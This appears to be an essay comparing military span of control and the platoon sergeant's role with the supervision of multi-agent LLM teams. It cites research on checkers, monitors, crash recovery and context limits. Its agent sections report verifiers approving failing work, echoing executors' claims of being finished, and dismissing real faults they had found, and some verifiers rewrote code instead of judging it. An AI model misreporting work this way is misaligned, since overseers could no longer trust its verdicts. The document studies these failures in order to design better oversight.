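Giving each supervisor fewer subordinates adds levels to an organization. If every supervisor directs four people, an organization with 64 workers needs 21 supervisors on three levels. If every supervisor directs eight, it needs nine on two levels. Suppose two workers have a disagreement that only a shared superior can settle, and the only one they share is at the top. The question has to pass through two intermediate supervisors on each side in the first organization, but only one in the second. Simon says a narrow span produces "excessive red tape", but he accepts that a leader with too many subordinates has less control over them.

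Simon illustrates this with two opposite recommendations for a small health department. In the first, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who gets drawn into details such as treatments at the clinic. The remedy is to appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse and put a medical officer in charge of the clinics. In the second, the department already has this extra level, which causes delays and keeps the four best-trained employees busy with administration. The remedy is to return the chief inspector and the head nurse to ordinary inspecting and nursing. Nine people would then report to the health officer, but this would add little work, because few matters need coordination and a secretary can handle the schedules.

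Both recommendations sound reasonable, but the first depends on how often the employees need the health officer's help, and the second on how rarely they need to coordinate with one another. Someone could find out both by watching the department for a few weeks. Simon's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a universal number, but it does not make the choice of a span arbitrary.

Simon also complains that supporters of a narrow span had proposed three, five and even eleven without explaining how they chose these numbers. The complaint is slightly unfair to Graicunas, whose explanation appeared in a book that Simon cites, but it is mostly right because Graicunas had assumed his limit. Lyndall Urwick, who had helped Graicunas with the original paper, answered the critics of narrow spans in 1956. According to *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011),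 he argued that the savings from a flatter organization had to be weighed against the confusion and indecision of an overloaded leader, which often cost more. He offered no way to measure either, and Nickols concludes that the right span is still a matter of judgment.

### What Army officers reported in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US Army considered removing layers of command, which would give each remaining commander more units to direct. In a study for the US Army Research Institute, *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon*, Ford, Mullen and Christ (1998) interviewed 55 officers about what had made command easier or harder. Eleven officers discussed operations such as the invasion of Panama, peacekeeping in Somalia and relief work after Hurricane Andrew, and none of the eleven named the number of subordinate units as a problem.

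The other 44 officers each discussed a combat mission. They rated seven factors on a scale from −3 (much harder) to +3 (much easier). These are the averages for the 41 officers who served between company and division level:

| Factor | What it includes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unit continuity | Leaders' experience with each other, the unit and its procedures | +1.88 |
| Individual characteristics | Skill and training of the commander, staff and subordinate leaders | +1.68 |
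| Technology | Radios and command systems | +1.27 |
| Organizational structure | Number and type of subordinate units, and how the staff is organized | +0.83 |
| Task characteristics | Specialized knowledge and coordination that the tasks require | −0.27 |
| External organizations | Other armed services, civilian officials and charities | −0.51 |
| Complexity of environment | Enemy, terrain, time pressure and ambiguity | −1.68 |

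Officers rated shared experience as the most helpful factor and a complex environment as the most harmful, but these ratings do not convert into numbers of subordinates. A +2 for shared experience meant that it had made one mission somewhat easier, and nobody asked the officers how many more units it would have allowed them to direct. The rating for organizational structure does not measure span of control alone, because it combines the number of subordinate units with other things, such as how well the staff was organized.

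The officers' comments about the number of units are more informative. Five brigade commanders had between six and eleven subordinate units. Only one, who had nine, called the number a hindrance, and no commander with eleven did. By Graicunas's formula, nine subordinates create 2,376 relationships and eleven create 11,374. Three battalion task force commanders had eight or nine units each, and one reported a slight hindrance. None of the six artillery commanders, who had five to eight units each, reported any hindrance.

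The consistent complaints came from officers in charge of supply, repair and medical care. Two of the three commanders of forward support battalions, which supply and repair a brigade's equipment, said the twelve units they were each responsible for were too many. The three commanders who ran support for a whole division had no trouble directing their own seven units, but were hindered by the number of other units they had to serve, which Ford and colleagues call the span of support. Hamilton and Graicunas left out this load because they looked only at relationships within the leader's own group. Ford and colleagues add that the lack of a settled relationship with the units they served seemed to do at least as much harm as the number of subordinates.

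All of this evidence comes from recollections. Nobody varied the number of subordinates or measured how well the officers commanded, and 41 of the 44 combat missions were training exercises. The researchers interviewed battalion and company officers in groups of six, with captains and lieutenant colonels in the same room, so a captain might well have hesitated to admit being overwhelmed. Ford and colleagues considered the sample too small to support definite conclusions.

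The interviews included no platoon leaders. The company commanders, one level up, gave little reason to assume that lieutenants could manage as many units as a brigade commander. None said their platoon leaders had made command easier, and three said the lieutenants' lack of skill had made it harder. A brigade commander also has a staff to collect reports and prepare decisions, while a lieutenant has a sergeant and a radio operator.

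Ford and colleagues reject the "rule of five", management consultants' advice that nobody should supervise more than five people. The rule drew on research about small groups and on speculation that the mind can handle only about seven items at once. Later research suggested that people can get around such limits when tasks are similar, work is standardized and communication is clear. Armies try to create these conditions with drills, procedures and a standard way of giving orders.

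### Orders, drills and standing procedures

The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's tasks until he has more than he can complete. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), uses his warning to support mission command, in which commanders let subordinates choose the method.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at the end. It helps subordinates decide what to do when the plan has failed and they have no new orders. According to *ADP 6-0*, the statement is probably too long if it is longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it easily. A squad leader should therefore know what both the lieutenant and the company commander want.

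Another tool is the five-paragraph order, which covers the situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies and care of the wounded), and command and signal (who is in charge and how to communicate). The fixed sequence gives the lieutenant a checklist and makes the order easier for squad leaders to follow.

Standing procedures and battle drills cover tasks that a unit does in much the same way every time. A procedure might explain how to report a casualty, and a drill might cover how to react when the enemy opens fire. *ADP 6-0* tells leaders never to repeat standing procedures in an order. An order can be short because the soldiers learned most of what they need during training. Fifteen of the officers Ford and colleagues interviewed said stable procedures had made command easier. One battalion commander whose unit had recently changed its role found command harder without them.

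Here is an invented order from a lieutenant to the leader of a platoon's first squad, with the decisions it leaves open.

| Paragraph | Order | Left to the squad leader |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | About six enemy soldiers were near the footbridge last night. Second squad will be on the hill north of the mill. | How to find out whether the enemy is still there |
| Mission | Secure the footbridge by 5:00 so that the company can cross at 6:00. | When to leave and which route to take |
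| Execution | I want the whole company across the river before the enemy notices. Do not fire north of the mill. | Where to put each fire team, and whether to avoid an enemy patrol, wait for it to leave or attack it |
| Sustainment | Carry water and ammunition for one day. Take any wounded to the platoon sergeant at the farm. | Who carries what, and who helps the wounded |
| Command and signal | I will be with second squad. Radio me when the bridge is secure, or as soon as you know you will be late. | Whether anything else is important enough to report |

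If all goes well, the lieutenant hears from this squad once before the crossing. If the squad finds the bridge destroyed, it can no longer carry out its mission, but the squad leader still knows that the company has to get across quietly and can start looking for a place to wade. The order doesn't list checking the bridge for explosives, so the squad leader has to infer it from the tasks that are listed. The U.S. Army's platoon manual calls this an implied task. The lieutenant takes one decision away from the squad leader by banning fire north of the mill, because the two squads might otherwise shoot at each other or have to coordinate their fire during the night.

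*ADP 6-0* gives an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's army, go as far into enemy country as he could and damage the enemy's resources for war. Grant left him free to do this in his own way, but asked him to send his plan as early as possible. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman set out his plan and explained that it would serve Grant's by keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Grant could therefore check, before the campaign began, that Sherman had understood him.

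A modern lieutenant does much the same on a smaller scale. Right after receiving the order, each squad leader gives a confirmation brief, repeating the mission, the intent, the squad's task and the time when the squad will get its orders. According to the platoon manual, the lieutenant should then listen to the squad leaders' own orders, watch rehearsals and check equipment. Good orders reduce the attention the lieutenant needs to give during the fight, partly because the lieutenant has supervised more beforehand. A lieutenant with eight squads would have eight sets of orders and rehearsals to check before the same deadline.

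Even careful preparation does not guarantee that subordinates will understand a leader's intent. In a test with four US Army battalions, sixteen company commanders wrote their own orders based on the battalion's order and briefed them to their battalion commander. Each then received two reports of events that the plan had not foreseen but to which the intent still applied. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent. Three of those matches were coincidences, and in three others the decision differed substantially from the one the battalion commander would have made, which leaves 11 matches. Company commanders who had worked longer for the same superior did not clearly do better. This is hard to reconcile with the high rating for shared experience in the interviews by Ford and colleagues, though sixteen officers are too few to settle the question.

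Leaders also cannot give every subordinate the same freedom all the time. *ADP 6-0* recommends tighter control when units must coordinate closely, when risks are high, or when training and trust are weak. During an air assault, for example, the flight and landing need precise timing, while movement on the ground afterward needs less detailed direction. The same commander with the same subordinates may therefore be overloaded during the landing and have attention to spare a few hours later.

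### What matters for any supervisor

Five of these influences are not specific to soldiers: how similar the tasks are, how much they depend on one another, how ambiguous they are, how skilled the subordinates are, and how good their reports are. They don't establish how many AI agents one supervisor can oversee, but each gives a reason to expect a higher or lower number.

A supervisor can use the same instructions and the same checks for agents doing similar tasks. The owner of the online shop with the wrong delivery dates could probably supervise ten agents translating product descriptions more easily than ten repairing unrelated faults. But a mistake in the shared instructions would affect all ten translations.

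Interdependence is probably the most important of the five. It accounts for the growth in Graicunas's formula and determines which of Simon's two recommendations for the health department makes sense. Ford and colleagues also concluded that coordinating with other units made command harder. Of the 29 officers they cite on this point, 17 had found their tasks more difficult than they expected, despite their training. A supervisor can sometimes remove the dependence in advance. If the shop owner's instructions require every program to store and pass on times in universal time, the agent working on the database and the agent working on the page don't have to agree on a time zone. The lieutenant's ban on firing north of the mill serves the same purpose.

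Ambiguity makes subordinates either ask questions or guess. In the interviews by Ford and colleagues, battalion officers rated the complexity of the environment −2.67 on average, the worst rating for any factor at any level, and seven of the nine complained about poor intelligence. Telling an agent to "fix the dates" may leave unclear whether customers should see their own local time or the shop's. Asking takes up the supervisor's time, but guessing may hide an error, so a supervisor who receives few questions is not necessarily giving clear instructions.

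Skilled subordinates need less help, but the supervisor has to know they are skilled. Eighteen officers above company level said good subordinate commanders had made their job easier, and three said poor ones had made it harder. *ADP 6-0* advises commanders to give more authority to people who have demonstrated their competence. The equivalent for an agent would be a record of results on similar work, since a weak agent can report as confidently as a strong one.

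Reports help most when the supervisor can check them easily. Factory output figures work well because anyone can count the products. A test that shows the delivery date a customer in Auckland would see is also easy to check, whereas a message that the repair is complete gives the supervisor only the agent's conclusion. Better communications equipment does not always help. One officer in the 1998 study complained that a new system had stopped commanders from listening in on other units' radio conversations, where they had picked up information without anyone having to report it.

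Poor reports can also make a supervisor's job feel easier, because unreported problems take up no time. The brigade commanders who felt comfortable with as many as eleven units may have supervised them well, or they may have missed errors that a commander with fewer units would have caught. Ford and colleagues asked how hard it was to command, so we can't tell from the answers which was true.

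## What the sergeant does and what could do it in an agent team

A lieutenant who misses a serious error may still hear about it from the platoon sergeant, who spends much of the time checking what soldiers have done. Agent teams can include a similar role, usually filled by an agent that checks the others' work. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such checkers sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes made the results worse.

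### The sergeant's work

Under the U.S. Army's platoon manual, the lieutenant has complete authority over the platoon and answers for everything it does or fails to do. The sergeant "assumes no formal duties except those prescribed by the platoon leader", but the manual lists twenty things that sergeants traditionally do, most of which belong to five jobs.

The sergeant advises the lieutenant on all platoon matters and helps write orders, for example by working out how much each soldier should carry. The sergeant also enforces standards, supervising inspections and rehearsals before an operation and coaching the squad leaders and team leaders at other times. Finally, the sergeant manages supplies and casualties, which after a fight means sharing out the remaining ammunition, asking the company for more, getting the wounded to a collection point and settling in replacements.

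The duties on the list also imply one that it doesn't name, which is telling the lieutenant bad news. The sergeant receives the squads' reports and keeps track of morale and health, and so will often be the first to know that a squad is exhausted or nearly out of water.

The sergeant's remaining job is to take command if the platoon loses its lieutenant. The sergeant prepares for this all the time, and has to understand what the lieutenant, the company commander and the battalion commander want. If the platoon loses the sergeant too, the leader of the weapons squad usually takes over. Team leaders prepare to act as squad leaders, and automatic riflemen as team leaders.

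### Why the lieutenant has less experience

An American platoon leader typically has less than three years of service, and the platoon sergeant has seven to fifteen. The lieutenant commands anyway because the Army selects its officers for education, training and aptitude, and the platoon is their first command on the way to larger ones. The post is therefore partly for training the lieutenant, and the sergeant does some of that training. Giving one of the two complete authority also lets the platoon act quickly and spares the squads from conflicting orders.

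The Army does not assume that a platoon leader and sergeant will get along. *A Guide for Effective Platoon Leader* (2018), from the Army's research institute, treats them as co-leaders and includes a discussion exercise to help them establish a working relationship. Robins (2025), in *The First 100 Days of Platoon Leadership, 2nd Edition*, calls their ability to work in tandem the catalyst for tactical superiority. These publications show what the Army believes, but neither is an experiment.

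Part of this reasoning does not apply to agents. A developer does not need to prepare a supervising agent for promotion and can put the most capable model in charge.

### Armies without the pairing

The German army of the Second World War often gave authority and experience to the same person. Battle Order's *German Rifle Company (May 1944)* lists 142 people but only two officers. One commanded the company and the other led the first platoon, while sergeants with the rank of Feldwebel led the second and third. In action, sergeants sometimes led all three, according to *Rank and Responsibility*, a page by historical re-enactors. The company list includes no separate platoon sergeant among the 33 people in each platoon.

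Other people did part of the missing sergeant's work. Every squad had a deputy leader, and the company had a medical sergeant and a baggage train of thirteen, with its own supply sergeant, cooks and wagons. The squads also did less by themselves than American ones. Their riflemen mostly protected the machine gun, so the platoon was the smallest unit in which one group could practically shoot while another moved. Germany was desperately short of men by then, so it may have combined the two jobs out of necessity. The German case shows that one experienced person could hold both jobs, but without a comparison of results we can't tell whether platoons fought as well that way.

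Russian lieutenants also do both jobs, but they have little experience to draw on. Britzky (2022), in *NCOs are the US military’s greatest strength*, an article about non-commissioned officers, explains how this came about. The Soviet army inherited capable sergeants from the tsars, but its conscription system offered them no career, so they left or became officers. In the 1960s and 1970s, equipment became too complicated to teach conscripts in the time available, and officers took over work that sergeants do in Western armies. Conscripts now serve twelve months, of which at most five are useful to the army, according to CSIS's *The Best or Worst of Both Worlds?*

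Mark Hertling, a retired American general, told Britzky that this system was a "huge" part of why Russia struggled in Ukraine in 2022. Inexperienced officers had no sergeant to turn to and had to do everything themselves. But the invasion also faced poor planning, low morale, shortages of fuel and food, and fierce resistance.

The lack of sergeants may also be a symptom of a wider culture. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Roots of Russian Military Dysfunction* (2023) traces it to centuries of autocracy and an unwillingness to let subordinates decide, and adds that accurate information often fails to reach the top. In Defense One (2022), the analyst Michael Kofman says Russian officers go to the front to see for themselves because the army does not delegate enough. He blames this partly on the missing sergeants and partly on the culture. Officers in such an army would probably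 not listen to good sergeants if they had them. The army may also need them less, because Russian tactics rely more on long-range firepower than on small teams that seize opportunities, a difference Breaking Defense (2021) discusses.

The two cases suggest that a platoon needs experience near the top, but not necessarily in a second person. A second person clearly adds time, since nobody can direct an attack and count ammunition at once. He is also a ready successor. The US Army's most senior sergeant told Britzky that if a platoon lost its lieutenant and had no sergeant to step up, it "would just stop". But in the parachute landings in Normandy in 1944, many units lost their senior sergeants along with their officers, and more junior soldiers took charge. This is a reason to prepare everyone to move up a level, which an army can do with or without a platoon sergeant.

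### Counterparts in an agent team

A single agent need not do all of the sergeant's jobs. Several of them suit ordinary programs that do not use a language model.

| Sergeant's job | Counterpart in an agent team | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the lieutenant | A second model that criticizes the plan before work starts | Memories of how these squads carried out similar plans |
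| Enforces standards | A checker of finished work, with tests it can run | A part in training the workers |
| Manages supplies | A program that limits spending and controls which files and tools each agent may use | Very little |
| Deals with casualties | A monitor that notices stalled agents and restarts or replaces them | Very little |
| Reports bad news | A log of failed tests that goes to the owner as well as the supervising agent | A sense of trouble that no test has picked up |
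| Takes command | Saved state from which a new supervising agent can resume | Anything the old one never wrote down |
| Knows the soldiers | No good match | |

*Maat* (2026) combines several of these counterparts in one system. When one agent hands a result to another, fixed rules check it for problems such as a missing required item. A monitor tracks whether agents are running properly, and a circuit breaker cuts off those that are not. The fixed rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, but an agent cannot get bad work approved by arguing for it.

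The sergeant's long experience with particular subordinates is the hardest thing to replace. After a year together, a sergeant knows which squad leader reports success too early and which one waits too long to ask for help. An agent starts a new task with no memory of its colleagues unless somebody saved that information, and even a record of past results covers only what somebody measured.

In the published work, the closest thing to a sergeant's experience is what a human engineer learned by correcting an agent. An Anthropic engineering article from March 2026 describes building an agent to check other agents' software. At first the agent would find a real fault, reason that it did not matter and approve the work. The engineer read the agent's records, looked for verdicts he or she disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the verdicts were reasonable.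 The engineer had learned the habits of one model, and a new model may have different ones.

### How often agent teams fail at checking

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts studied about 150 of them closely and identified fourteen kinds of failure. A language model, whose labels agreed well with those of human experts, then labeled the full collection.

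| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is complete (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | about 32% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Wrong verdicts (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

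Nearly a quarter of the failures were therefore verification failures. That share includes cases of stopping too early, which are not really checking mistakes, and it falls to 17.3% without them. Repeating steps and not recognizing that a task was finished together account for 28.1% of failures, so a monitor that notices when agents are stuck in a loop might have had more failures to catch than a checker.

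These shares don't measure how many failures a good checker could prevent. Ignoring a requirement counts as a design failure, but a checker could still catch the result before it reaches the user. The percentages also come from teams built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models may well fail in different proportions.

Many of the verifiers that Cemri and colleagues studied made only superficial checks. One agent team, ChatDev, wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although it had not been tested against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a step to check whether a program met the user's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate improved by 15.6% with the same underlying model.

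*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses these categories to argue for moving some of the work into ordinary software. In its design, a program keeps track of progress, decides when to stop and verifies results, while the language model only reasons about causes. The paper argues that this eliminates the design and verification failures, which make up more than two-thirds of the total. That seems too optimistic for verification, because a program can reliably record which steps are finished and still apply the wrong test every time.

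A checker's correct verdict must also lead to action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy for agents that cannot see one another's work, includes a failure called "detection without consequence", in which an agent notices a problem and nothing happens. A platoon sergeant has a lieutenant who is supposed to listen, and a checker needs either someone in that role or the power to hold work back.

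### Teams with and without a checker

In the largest of these comparisons, teams scored higher on average without a checker. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave each task to a planner, an executor and a verifier. The planner could read the full requirements but not change any files, the executor could change files but saw only the planner's summary, and the verifier read the requirements and the executor's evidence and gave the final verdict. The operating system enforced these limits, so no agent could do another's job. On 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

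The verifiers were far too lenient. In a separate set of runs with mixed models, they approved 49.4% of the work that an automatic grader rejected and turned down less than 19% of the work that it passed. The verifier gave no verdict in 942 cases, and including these lowers the wrong-approval rate to 22.3%. Kim and colleagues examined 384 of the wrong approvals and found that some verifiers had not looked at the evidence and others had repeated the executor's claim that it was finished.

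Some verifiers tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. They did this 3.6 times as often when only their instructions defined the role as when the operating system enforced it, yet the teams passed about as many tasks either way. A verifier that rewrites the code can no longer check it independently. Similarly, the assistant squad leader in one of the Army's 1950s trials was too busy firing his own weapon to help.

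The 5.5-point loss probably makes checkers look worse than they are. Every agent in that comparison ran on Gemini-3 Flash, the most lenient of the three models in the mixed runs. It approved 77% of failing work in those runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini. All three were small models, and stronger ones were available at the time.

In another experiment, the checker's ability relative to the planner's made a large difference. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had a second model check each plan before it was carried out. The checker looked for missing steps, steps that would not work and steps in the wrong order. It approved the plan unless it found a specific defect, and could send it back up to twice. The same model, MiniMax-M2.7, carried out every plan.

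| Planner | Reviewer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | None | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% |

GPT-5.4 was the better planner. When it reviewed the weaker planner's work, the result rose by about 14 points, slightly above what GPT-5.4 achieved planning alone. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one, the result fell by 5 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a reviewer is worth adding only if it could have planned better than the planner. Of all these experiments, the weaker planner with the stronger reviewer is the closest match to a new lieutenant with an experienced sergeant. Its result suggests that the pairing works because of the sergeant's experience, not simply because there are two of them.

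It also suggests that having the stronger model review rather than plan saves money, because reviewing a short plan takes less work than writing one. The best team cost $0.039 per task, compared with $0.070 when GPT-5.4 both planned and reviewed. But its advantage over GPT-5.4 planning alone was only 3.4 points on one benchmark, so it may not hold elsewhere.

A checker can also do well without being a stronger model if it can try out the product. Anthropic's checker clicked through the running software as a user would. Before each stage of work, it and the agent writing the code agreed on criteria for what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 of them. According to Nextpoint's summary of the figures, a single agent given a one-sentence request for a program for making video games took 20 minutes and $9, and produced a game in which nothing responded to the controls. The team with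 a planner and a checker took six hours and $200, and produced a playable game. The comparison does not isolate the checker's effect, because the planner had also turned the request into a much more ambitious design.

A checker needs rules and evidence as much as it needs access to the product. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system that builds checkers, scored how well their verdicts agreed with the truth, with 1 as a perfect score. On customer-service conversations, removing the business rules that the task did not state lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.472. On programming tasks, removing them did not change the score, presumably because the request and the code already contained what the checker needed.

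Some useful checks are very simple. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) tested one that checked only whether an action was physically possible in a simulated world. It raised success rates by 2 to 7% without extra training or computing. In *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026), an agent team that wrote research reports completed only 68 of 100 tasks after the researchers removed its verifier. Fourteen of the failures came during planning, from problems such as unreadable output, repetition and wrong tool calls. Besides judging reports, the verifier had therefore done much of a monitor's job by keeping the team running.

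A checker is also more likely to be worth paying for when the task is hard. In the TeamBench experiment, full teams beat a single agent by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks that were hardest for the single agent. On the easiest three-fifths, they did worse by 7 to 10 points, partly because verifiers interfered with work that would have passed. Anthropic found much the same when it moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. One agent could now often do tasks that had needed the checker, and on those tasks the checker wasted money. It still helped with tasks that were near the limit of the model's ability. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the checker found that the recording button did not record anything.

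A checker that runs on the same model as the worker may miss the same errors. The best safeguard is probably to give the checker something the worker lacks, such as a better model, an independent test or a rule the worker never saw.

### When the supervising agent crashes

Checking does not help if the supervising agent stops. Suppose the online shop with the wrong delivery dates is in New York, where local time is five hours behind universal time in winter. The supervising agent decides that every program will store universal time and convert it only for display. It divides the work into five parts: the database, the product page, the checkout, the confirmation email and the warehouse labels. It crashes an hour later, at 10:00.

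Without a second-in-command, nobody notices that the supervising agent has stopped running. The subordinate agents finish their parts and send their reports to it anyway. At noon the owner gives the original request to a new supervising agent, which finds that the times in the database do not match the shop's clock. It mistakes this for the fault and has an agent add five hours to every time, although the first team had already done so. Before the repair, only customers abroad saw wrong dates. Now a customer in New York whose parcel is due at 8:00 p.m. on Monday sees Tuesday as the delivery date.

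With a second, a simple monitor expects a signal from the supervising agent every five minutes. When none arrives at 10:05, it withdraws the agent's permission to assign work or change files, in case the agent is slow and not dead, and starts a replacement. The old supervising agent had updated this file whenever something changed:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Fix the delivery dates for customers abroad |
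| Decision | Store universal time everywhere and convert only for display |
| Finished and tested | Database and product page. Do not convert the database again. |
| Finished, not tested | Checkout |
| In progress | Confirmation email |
| Not started | Warehouse labels |
| Budget | $18 of $40 spent |

The replacement compares the file with the database, since the last entry may be out of date. It then has the checkout tested, waits for the email and assigns the labels. Finally, a checker places a test order for Auckland and looks at the date in every part of the shop. If the replacement crashes too, the monitor alerts the owner instead of retrying forever, because something in the task itself may be causing the crashes.

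The nearest real case is a technique Anthropic used with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled. The developers cleared the window and started a fresh agent, which continued from a file describing the current state and the next steps. These handovers were planned, which made them easier than recovering from a crash because the old agent could finish its notes. They added cost and delay, and Anthropic dropped them once Opus 4.5 no longer needed them.

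Even a good file may not be enough. In the TeamBench experiment, the planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements on average, but only 24% appeared in the executors' actions. An executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording, so the real loss was probably smaller. A sergeant who takes over has followed the operation from the start and does not depend on the lieutenant's notes. If the email agent had already misread its instructions twice that morning and nobody had recorded it, the replacement would have no reason to check its work more closely.

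## How many agents one supervising agent can direct

In some published experiments, adding agents stopped helping at three or four. In others the limit was higher, and one team was still improving with ten subordinates. The limit depends heavily on whether each extra agent adds its own computing budget and on how much of its work the supervising agent has to read. These experiments measured the productive span. None of them varied the number of subordinates and counted how many serious errors the supervising agent caught, so they don't establish the oversight span.

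### One cycle of delegation

A supervising agent usually works in cycles. It divides the task, briefs its subordinates, waits for them, reads their reports, resolves any conflicts and combines the results, then may start again. Suppose the supervising agent at the online shop with the wrong delivery dates already has five subordinates and is considering a sixth for the page where customers arrange returns.

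To divide the task again, the supervising agent needs a piece of work that the sixth agent can do without waiting for the others. The returns page may qualify, but if it takes its dates from the checkout, which another agent is still repairing, the sixth agent has to wait or guess the dates. A supervising agent tends to make the obvious divisions first, so each new piece is likely to depend more on the others than the last one did.

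The sixth agent also needs a briefing, and a good one takes some thought. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervising agent that does none of the work itself. For each subtask, it creates a subordinate by choosing an instruction, background, tools and a model. The paper compares three ways of providing the background, using 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Subordinates scored 86% with only the instruction, 84% with all the supervising agent's information, and 96% with a selection of it.

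The real gap is probably smaller, because the paper's scores for three levels of difficulty imply 46 correct answers out of 50 (92%) with selected background and 42 (84%) with either none or all of it. It is still plausible, as Ruan and colleagues suggest, that subordinates without background lacked details from earlier steps and that those with all of it had to work through irrelevant material. Selecting background takes the supervising agent more effort than sending all or none, because it must decide separately for each subordinate. A lieutenant can save some of this effort by giving every squad the same commander's intent. The system delegated one subtask at a time, so the experiment provides evidence about how to brief subordinates but not about how many one supervisor can direct.

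A supervising agent waits longer as its team grows, because the slowest subordinate determines when it can continue. *WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for collecting information from many sources. The supervising agent's only tool sends out a batch of subtasks, and the agent then stays idle until every subordinate has finished. If each subordinate has an independent one-in-ten chance of running late, at least one will be late in 41% of rounds with a team of five, and in 88% with a team of twenty.

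Some kinds of work can avoid this. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machine-learning research that gives each worker a new experiment as soon as it finishes the previous one. The shop's supervising agent cannot do this if it needs all six repairs before it can test an order.

The supervising agent then reads the reports, which take up space in its context window, and deals with any conflicts between them. Any two subordinates' reports can conflict, so adding a sixth subordinate raises the number of possible pairs from ten to fifteen. The rule that every program stores universal time prevents many of these conflicts, but the supervising agent still has to check that every subordinate followed it. Finally, it puts the parts together and places a test order for Auckland. If the date is wrong, it has to look for the cause in six places instead of five.

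### How many reports fit in the context window

The cost of reading is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the supervising agent has 160,000 tokens of context free for reports, after its instructions and the owner's request, and expects ten rounds of work. If it keeps every report, the largest team it can have is

number of subordinates = 160,000 ÷ (10 × tokens per report).

If each report is 4,000 tokens long, one subordinate's reports take up 40,000 tokens over the ten rounds, so four subordinates fit. Cutting reports to 500 tokens reduces that total to 5,000, so 32 fit. The table's last column assumes that each subordinate uses 40,000 tokens per round for its own work, including its reasoning, the files it opens and its tool output.

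| Tokens per report | Tokens per subordinate over ten rounds | Subordinates that fit | Length of report compared with the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 4 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 8 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 16 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 32 | 1.25% |

The supervising agent reads 160,000 tokens in every row, but the team of 32 does eight times as much work as the team of four. A report of 500 tokens is about 375 words, enough to list the changed files and the tests that passed. The subordinate might also mention that it assumed local time, if it realized that this mattered. Subordinates decide what to leave out of a short report, and they cannot report an error they have not noticed. A longer report gives the supervising agent a chance to notice it.

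The first row matches the four squad leaders in an American platoon only by coincidence. A supervising agent with a million free tokens could keep 4,000-token reports from 25 subordinates. One with the original 160,000 tokens could take reports from 40 subordinates if it deleted each round's reports before the next, but it could not then compare an agent's current report with the one from three rounds earlier.

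A supervising agent can also keep notes, which is a middle course between rereading everything and relying on short reports. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a supervising agent and three subordinates a shared store for the analysis of the question, previous steps, tool results and remaining goals. At each step the supervising agent worked out the state of the task from this store instead of rereading the whole conversation. The four agents together used 43% fewer tokens than a single agent that reread everything. Such notes would leave the supervisor room for more subordinates, but they can lose the same details that a short report does.

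All of these numbers are upper limits because they are based on how much text a supervising agent can hold. A model may well miss an important sentence when its context window is full. In the briefing experiment by Ruan and colleagues, subordinates given the full background did no better than those given none.

### A comparison of 260 team configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of when teams help. The researchers, a different group from the one that built TeamBench, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave every structure the same instructions, tools and total computing power, so a team could not do better simply by using more computing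 power.

They tested a single agent and four kinds of team. In the first, three agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, three agents debated as peers. In the third, a supervising agent and three subordinates worked together for up to five rounds. The fourth added messages between the subordinates.

The results varied enormously with the task. The percentages for teams in this table are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

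| Task | Single agent's success rate | Team with a supervising agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | Supervised, +80.8% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | Peer debate, +9.2% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | Peer debate, +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | Supervised with peer messages, −2.1% |
| Work at the command line | 34.4% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
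| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | Supervised with peer messages, −39.1% |

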